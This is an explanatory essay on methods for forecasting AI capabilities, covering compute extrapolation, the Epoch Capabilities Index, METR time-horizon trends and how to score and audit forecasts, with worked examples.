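# Aggregate trends and task-by-task analysis in forecasting AI capabilities

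## What are the two ways of forecasting AI capabilities?

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Officials use these estimates to set policy, investors to decide where to put money, and AI laboratories to plan their research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sorts the quantitative work into expert surveys, prediction markets, models of computing power, and the extension of measured trends. With any of these methods, a forecaster can either follow one broad measure of progress and infer particular abilities from it, or take the abilities one at a time and identify the obstacles to each.

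Take a single question: when will AI do a software engineer's job?

A forecaster starting from a broad measure might use ratings from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR rates each system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the working time a skilled person would need. The latest ratings are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best systems now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Suppose an AI can do the job if it can complete a project of one working year, say 50 weeks. Going from 1 week to 50 takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at 3.6 months each, which gives a forecast of summer 2028.

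A forecaster who starts from the tasks would list what the engineer does all year: write code to a clear specification, fix bugs, work out what users need, decide what is worth building, and judge whether a design will hold up. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result, which include much of the coding but not the judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. On this view, the job stays human until AI can supply that kind of judgement, and nobody has a steady trend in it to extrapolate. The forecaster would therefore predict that AI will take over the job later than its coding skills suggest, and could give a date only if they can say what would fix the judgement problem.

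The two answers differ even though both use the same METR update. Someone who thinks a one-year project is too short can use a four-year project instead, which makes the calculated date only seven months later. But if judgement does not improve along with task length, changing the project length will not fix the calculation.

### Basic terms

A *top-down forecast* extends one broad measure of AI progress and uses it to predict particular abilities. A *bottom-up forecast* assesses particular tasks one by one and combines the results into an overall picture. A top-down forecast can also be split into parts. *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter, recommends estimating the growth of computing power, the improvement of algorithms and the limits of hardware separately, then combining the estimates. This method is still top-down because all three are components of a broad measure, and estimating them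 doesn't require examining any particular task.

A *model* is a trained AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Its *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Sarma and colleagues estimate that the training compute of leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score models. Because the problems stay the same as models improve, a benchmark eventually reaches *saturation*, when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates one model from another. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects released in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with roughly 90% for human experts, and later models scored in the high 80s, within a few points of each other. Broader measures partly address this problem. A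 *capability index* is a single score for a model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

A *milestone* is a dated, checkable AI achievement that can show whether a forecast was right. A *bottleneck* is a task AI cannot yet do, or a skill it lacks, that limits the output of the whole job. If AI writes code ten times faster but a person must still decide what to write, the time that person takes to decide limits how fast the job gets done.

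### The unit and the evidence

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts extrapolating from past capabilities with reasoning from first principles about how hard a task is. This distinction corresponds poorly to the one between top-down and bottom-up forecasting. Erdil's own first-principles argument is top-down, since it starts from a very broad quantity, the computing power of the human brain. Extrapolation can also be bottom-up, as when a forecaster extrapolates the score on one exam.

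It is better to classify a forecast separately by what it predicts (a broad measure or performance on a single task) and by what evidence supports it (past trends or reasoning about what success requires), which gives four combinations.

| | Evidence from past trends | Evidence from what the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| **A broad measure** | *Time-horizon trend.* The length of tasks that models complete doubles every few months; extend the line to a chosen length. | *Brain-compute estimate.* The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second; ask when developers can match it, and with what algorithms. |
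| **A single task** | *Score trend on one benchmark.* On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the best scores rose from about 8% to 37% over a few generations of models; extend the line towards the top. | *Analysis of a task's difficulty.* For scientific reasoning, ask how much training data exists, how cheaply anyone can check an answer, and how good humans are at it to begin with. |

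Keeping the two questions apart is useful in practice because different kinds of forecast go wrong in different ways. A time-horizon trend can continue exactly as predicted and still mislead someone who cares about a skill that does not improve along with it. The weak point of a brain-compute estimate is usually the algorithm, since a developer can own enough hardware and not know how to use it as well as a brain does. On a benchmark where models still fail nearly everything, a straight line through the scores may put success decades away, and such lines have a poor record. An analyst of task difficulty can identify a real obstacle that engineers then find a way around. A case where extrapolation beat analysis may therefore show only that one kind of extrapolation beat one kind of analysis.

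Forecasters in the same cell of the table can also disagree. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding, with the time-horizon trend as a main input. One of its parameters controls whether successive doublings get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that this parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

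### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it has a date, a probability, and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast with all three. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured on software tasks by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a value below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40 hours.

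Even this careful forecast depends heavily on the rule for resolving it. By March METR had put a new model at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because few of the test tasks were long enough to challenge the model. In November METR published results from an enlarged set with much longer tasks, and the reported figure of a working week is right around Cotra's 40-hour mark. A forecaster who hasn't decided in advance whether 40 hours on the new tasks counts as 40 hours on the old ones will have to decide after seeing the result.

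Loose wording of a milestone can affect a forecast more than any other factor. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the same chance for full automation of labour at 2116. The later date allows for economic deployment as well as ability, but deployment seems unlikely to account for all 69 years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines its "Automated Coder" milestone as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. That definition is vivid but hard to check, because a company is unlikely to announce such a preference as soon as it forms.

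The same forecast shows why a single date is a poor summary of what someone believes:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's middle dates for Automated Coder are about two years apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. If Automated Coder has not arrived by 2035, Kokotajlo will have been badly wrong and Lifland only mildly wrong. Comparing only their middle dates would hide most of that difference.

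Scoring rules measure how well a probabilistic forecast did. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave probability *p* to what happened scores ln *p*, so certainty in the true outcome scores 0 and anything less scores below 0. A forecaster who said 50% scores −0.69, and one who said 4% scores −3.2. The rule rewards honesty, since a forecaster who believes 30% expects the best average score from saying 30%. The same probabilities also show how far an event should shift trust between two methods. If someone trusts both equally and then sees an event to which one gave 50% and the other 4%, the odds should become 12.5 to 1 in favour of the method that gave 50%. Two point estimates can't be compared this way, because a two-year error counts heavily against a confident forecaster but only slightly against an unsure one, and a point estimate doesn't include the forecaster's confidence.

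In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They reported that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. It is too early to apply the full penalty of 3.2 to their forecast, because METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and the forecast looks much better if the true figure is near the bottom of that range.

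Forecasters also revise their forecasts. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. One of these dates will look better than the others in hindsight, so each version has to be dated and scored separately.

Nobody has a track record on the largest question, when AI will match people across the board, because it has not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 old predictions on the subject, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The substitutes for a track record are milestones and *backtests*, in which someone runs a forecasting method on past data using only what people knew at the earlier date. Backtests are useful and take little effort, but whoever picks the method already knows what happened.

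### Giving a method the credit

When a forecast scores well, more than one method has usually contributed to it. For Cotra's forecast, the long-run trend alone implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress looked faster. If the final figure is 40, the trend alone gave about half the right number, and Cotra's judgement moved the forecast in the right direction but not far enough. Readers can see this only because Cotra published both numbers. If they had seen only the 24, they would have blamed extrapolation for a figure that came partly from judgement.

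The two methods are harder to separate in more elaborate forecasts. Lifland and colleagues offer a simple top-down formula based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today, assumes that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and expects Automated Coder to arrive when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The 5-month doubling time is partly a judgment. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested something nearer 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo lengthened it partly out of respect for colleagues who sensed slower growth. His overall forecast combines three ways of setting the bar for Automated Coder (uplift, time horizons and company revenue) and gives November 2027, half a year before the simple formula's date. If Automated Coder does arrive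 that November, Kokotajlo would deserve credit, but the uplift formula would deserve little or none.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors find somewhat encouraging. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be, because all three feed the same larger model.

Forecasts therefore give clean evidence about a method only when the forecaster wrote down the method beforehand, along with any adjustments to its output. Otherwise, a good track record is evidence about the forecaster, whose excellent instincts may have made up for a mediocre method.

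### Three targets

Forecasts of AI capabilities predict benchmark scores, performance on real work, or the pace of AI R&D, which is the research and engineering that people (and increasingly AI) do to make new models. A method can predict one of these well and another badly.

Benchmark scores are the easiest to forecast and to check, but they overrepresent certain kinds of task. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for acceleration in AI progress, the three measures that showed it mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. People who share METR's graph online often overlook this limit. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says the usual subtext is that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the graph measures software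 tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI for real work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam reconstructed the benchmark horizons from capability-index scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but only a very large error in the reconstruction would close a gap of that size. Ability on real work also differs from use. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

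The pace of AI R&D differs from employee productivity because research needs computing power and experiments as well as labour. Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by much less than 1.7 times, which is why Lifland and colleagues find a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress so surprising.

Assessments of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, differ widely. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that progress was 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. Naam finds the scenario too optimistic by a factor of more than 100 on the length of real research tasks. If METR's November estimate is right, AI is already speeding up AI research by an amount that the scenario did not predict for another five months.

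## How are forecasts made from compute and combined benchmark scores?

Besides METR's time horizons, top-down forecasters mostly extend trends in two broad measures, the computing power used to train AI and a combined score on many benchmarks. Compute is easier to project because it depends on budgets and chips, but it is an input rather than a measure of ability. A combined score measures ability more directly, though it is harder to know what will keep it rising.

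### From compute to a date

A compute forecast starts with an estimate of how much training compute would be enough for some level of AI. The forecaster then projects how much developers will spend on their largest training run and how much computation a dollar will buy, and adjusts for better algorithms. The forecast is the first year in which the largest training run would reach the estimated amount.

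Forecasters adjust for better algorithms by using *effective compute*, which is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If developers now need half as much compute as in 2024 to reach the same performance, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP relative to 2024.

Suppose a capability requires a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If each year spending triples, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and algorithms become 6 times as efficient, then effective compute grows about 25-fold a year (3 × 1.4 × 6). A million-fold increase then takes log 10⁶ / log 25 ≈ 4.3 years. No company can triple its budget forever, and if spending levels off after two years, the same increase takes 5.5 years.

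The result is very sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. The wait in the example is 9.6 years at 1, which means no algorithmic progress, and 2.6 years at 50.

The requirement is even harder to estimate, and early forecasters based their estimates on the brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He extrapolated the fall in the price of computation and expected human-level AI in 2029. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict 2010, and by 1999 had moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil kept the 2029 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

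Operations per second measure the computing power needed to run a brain, but not the total computation needed to train one. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the training requirement for transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived about 10⁹ seconds, so if training an AI takes as much computation as a brain performs by that age, it takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. If training has to repeat the work of evolution, it takes about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave these extremes little weight and relied mostly on intermediate estimates, based on how much data a brain-sized neural network would need. The median date for transformative AI was 2050.

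Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022, partly on the view that less capable AI would be enough to be transformative. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which also converts compute into a share of tasks automated, gave a median of 2040 when it came out. With the faster progress in compute and algorithms observed since, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues place the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s. Some forecasters no longer use the brain to estimate how much compute is needed. AI Futures Project, for example, still projects compute but estimates the requirement by extending METR's time horizons.

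The weakest step in these forecasts is the one from compute to what a model can do. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute near 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twenty times the anchor based on the computation a human brain does while growing up, yet GPT-4 did not transform the economy. Its algorithms were surely worse than the brain's, but then the compute requirement depends on how much worse, and the only way to find that out is to look at what models can do. Sarma and colleagues are right that compute trends carry real information, because they follow from hardware economics, but that information is about the input to training rather than the capabilities that result.

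### One score from many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues start from the other end, with test results. To get around saturation, they borrow a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It puts every model and every benchmark on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

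Suppose an older model took an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a newer model took the medium one and a hard one. They share only the medium benchmark. Set its difficulty at 0 and, to keep things simple, every slope at 1. The older model scored 20% on it, so its ability is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The newer model scored 80%, so its ability is +1.39. The older model also scored 80% on the easy benchmark, which means that its ability is 1.39 above that benchmark's difficulty, and the difficulty must be −2.77. By the same reasoning the hard benchmark, where the newer model scored 20%, has a difficulty of +2.77. The formula then fills in the two tests that nobody ran:

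| | Easy (−2.77) | Medium (0) | Hard (+2.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older model (−1.39)** | 80% | 20% | 1.5% (predicted) |
| **Newer model (+1.39)** | 98.5% (predicted) | 80% | 20% |

The comparison depends entirely on the medium benchmark. If its slope is 2 instead of 1, the estimated gap in ability halves, and the older model's predicted score on the hard benchmark rises from 1.5% to about 6%. The slope can't be estimated from two models, so the method needs many overlapping results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the recorded scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at 0 and its slope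 at 1.

The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so a steady rise in ability over time would be a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. Anyone who uses the index to predict when models will do well on a very hard benchmark is therefore likely to predict too late a date.

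### The trend and its projection

The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Three more years at this rate would add 1.65 units and put the best model at about 4.3 in October 2028. The paper gives roughly 4.4, and one of its captions gives a gain of 1.8, so the decimal place is not very reliable.

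A single straight line also can't show a change in the rate of progress. When Ho and colleagues let the slope change once, the best fit had it rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. Extending the faster rate from GPT-5 gives a score of 4.7 by October 2028, while the slower rate gives 3.7. Their test for acceleration has a high false positive rate, 38% on simulated data with no acceleration.

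Better evidence for the bend comes from Epoch AI, which compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. On the three measures that sped up, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests developers have not been training models for those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a bend would have been hard to detect.

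Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of the index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models' scores have risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI had earlier split the data by date instead of by model type and found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after.

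The current trend line reaches about 195 in October 2028. The paper's forecast of 4.3 converts to about 189 on the same scale. A year of new models has therefore raised the projection by roughly five months' worth of progress, so the linear forecast has held up fairly well.

The slope has not clearly changed in 2026. The record rose from 155.1 in December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Pro, to 162.5 in June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, a rate of about 15 points a year. No model in Epoch's data beat that score over the summer, and by mid-August the record was 2 points below the trend line. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the line reaches 166 in late September. A moderate change of pace would be hard to see this soon. If growth had risen to 20 points a year in June, the record would now be only 3 points above the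 line, which is about the uncertainty in one leading model's score.

An ECI value is abstract on its own, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so a forecaster has to convert it into something concrete, such as expected benchmark scores or time horizons. The result depends on the benchmark's slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ECI, so the same steady trend can produce gradual gains on one benchmark and rapid gains on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If leading models gained 14 ECI points a year, that improvement would take them about two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

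A single overall score also doesn't show how models differ by field. Lee finds that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks but 164 on one of software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 despite a lower overall score. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress on the main trend. The overall index is an even weaker guide to real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that the index's two leading models fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees on Epoch's own tasks.

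### Joining the index to compute

The index gives forecasters a way to examine the weak link directly. Among models built with the same recipe, Ho and colleagues expect ability to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k ln F + b

*F* is training compute, *k* is how much ability rises with extra compute, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. Measured values of *k* averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.30 a year. The sixfold figure comes from converting that rise into compute, since it is equivalent to cutting the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

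If physical compute grows fivefold a year, a rate within the range that Sarma and colleagues report, it adds another 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 units a year. On these figures, compute and algorithms each contribute about half of the trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, ability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, though anything from 0.1 to 0.5 is possible. So a forecaster who extends the ECI line to 2028 also assumes that compute will keep growing, whether or not they say so.

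The even split is uncertain, however. In the two older Llama families, *k* was 0.18 and 0.20, which implies that algorithms become 4 or 5 times as efficient each year. In Llama 3.1 it was 0.12, which implies that they become 20 times as efficient. Each family had only four models. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. They also assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which they didn't have the data to check.

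More data would help, but Epoch AI has pointed out that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, which are the models that set the records.

### How good are the records?

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 have a training compute estimate, 26 have a METR time horizon, and only seven have both.

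Which data are missing depends largely on whether a system is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, and none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon but only 8 have a compute estimate, and none of those 8 came out in 2026. Statisticians can often work around data that are missing at random, but these are missing because companies choose what to disclose, so a forecaster would be wrong to treat the gaps as random.

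Seven systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon. More probably have both a compute estimate and an ECI score, because the ECI covers many open-weight models. But the additional systems would mostly be open-weight, so they would help little in estimating how compute affects the best closed models.

A less obvious problem is that revising a benchmark can change the measured growth rate. When METR moved from version 1.0 of its time-horizon measurements to version 1.1, seven systems had results on both. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of the old and new results and found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every time horizon by the same factor, without changing the growth rate. With a slope of 1.21, one doubling on the old version is 1.21 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of 7 months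 becomes 5.8 months even though no model has improved. METR revised its tasks again in November, after the audit.

Whether scores on two benchmarks differ by a simple shift can depend on the scale used. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 on a logistic scale, close to the 1 that a simple shift would give, but 1.31 on raw percentages. Six or seven shared systems are too few to settle such questions. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 23 to 31 systems.

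The ECI handles some revisions better because it estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, but Epoch still has to make choices that affect the scores. For example, the original version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers. Epoch sensibly corrects for this by counting 57% as full marks, so a raw score of 30% becomes 53% (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*).

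Perfect scores are also hard to handle. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents a new way of fitting the index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. This method can't use a score of exactly 100%, so it treats 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. The likely reason is that, under the index's formula, a score of 99.9% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope implies an ability 11 ECI points higher than a score of 99% does. That difference equals more than nine months of progress, though the effect should be smaller in the full fit, which draws on many benchmarks.

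Finally, Costa finds that few sources supply the data. Of 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, which makes the data as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally large sources. This somewhat overstates the problem, because METR reports both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, which would account for all 52 results, and the ECI draws on dozens of benchmarks from many developers. Costa also chose the 62 systems partly to suit the planned forecast, so the percentages describe that selection and not the whole field. Still, a flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52 results, and agreement among them would not reveal it.

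### How much confidence these forecasts deserve

A forecast of next year's ECI deserves a fair amount of trust. Epoch's trend gives a score of 170 for a new record-setting model released on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. The interval spans about nine months of progress. It accounts for noise in the scores and the scatter of models around the trend line, but it assumes that the trend continues.

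A forecast made on that assumption in September 2024 would have been far too low. Extending the non-reasoning trend by two years gives a score of about 145 for September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The difference of about 21 points is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Most of it came from one new training method, which no one could have predicted from the earlier scores.

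Costa asks forecasters to show where the extrapolation begins, not to stop forecasting. A forecaster should state the exact target, the version of each benchmark and how it connects to earlier versions, the systems for which both compute and ability are known, and a backtest fixed in advance. Those details would help readers most with forecasts that go from compute to a named ability and a date, which deserve the least confidence. In the million-fold example, the published range for algorithmic progress was enough to spread the date from 2.6 to 9.6 years away, even with the requirement treated as known. Anyone who gives a much narrower range from compute alone is also relying on judgement.

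## How is the length of tasks AI can do extrapolated, and how sure is the trend?

METR's time horizons are easier to interpret than an ECI score because they are measured in hours of skilled human work. But every horizon depends on a small set of tasks and on estimates of how long people need to complete them. The growth rate is better established than any single model's horizon.

### From tasks to a trend line

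Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, takes 8 hours.

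Next, the researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human time.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

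P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Each task's weight is one over the square root of the size of its family of similar tasks, which keeps a large family from dominating the fit.

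In the paper, 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of 5 corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 5 hours has an 80% horizon of 1 hour, and the curve gives it an 88% chance of success on a half-hour task and 12% on a 50-hour task. Its 99% horizon on the same curve is about a minute and a half, but that figure is unreliable. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

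The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the method does not force the points onto a line, because it estimates the horizons without using release dates.

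A 5-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the AI can work alone. The AI is usually several times faster on tasks it completes. The human is also assumed to be new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave issues from METR's own code to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. At that ratio, a 40-hour task might take a maintainer 2 to 8 hours.

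A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

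People quote three doubling times for this trend. These cover different periods and different sets of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, even though they look like steady acceleration when listed in order.

The first is from the 2025 paper, which found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then compared doubling times on the two suites:

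| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time usually given as 4 months is the 131 days in the middle row. Starting the trend line in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165 even on the original task suite, so nearly half of the drop from 196 to 131 days comes from the later start rather than the new tasks.

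The rest came with the new suite, which lowered the ratings of old models and raised those of new ones. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34. This is the stretching of the scale that Costa measured. METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023 lies inside the old confidence interval, but that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes what might happen with a completely fresh set of tasks and the two suites share most of theirs. METR thinks the shift arose because the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

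The third figure comes from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks. Faisal reports it as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is shorter than January's figure for models since 2023 but longer than January's figure for models since 2024, so the drop from 4 months to 3.6 is not by itself evidence that progress sped up again in 2026.

### One year's growth, worked through

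METR first put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. If the doubling time is *d* months, a year of growth multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/d):

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 39 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 49 hours |

The newest reported horizon, for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, is about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the 4-month doubling trend was almost exactly right and the 7-month trend was far too low.

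But the match is partly luck. Time Horizon 1.1 re-rated Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, which raises the three projections to about 18, 43 and 54 hours. METR also dates models by their release, and GPT-6 Astra was available by September, about ten months after Opus 4.5. Growth from 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours in ten months means doubling every 3.4 months.

The change of tasks is a bigger complication. The starting figure comes from a suite with no task longer than 30 hours, and the 40-hour figure comes from one with many more long tasks, so we can't tell from the two figures alone how much of the rise came from better models and how much from the new tasks. Still, the old 7-month trend is hard to reconcile with the 40-hour figure. To reach 40 hours at that rate, Opus 4.5 would have had to start at about 12 hours, which is at the top of the interval METR gave it in January (2 hours 50 minutes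 to 12 hours 9 minutes).

### How well a single horizon is known

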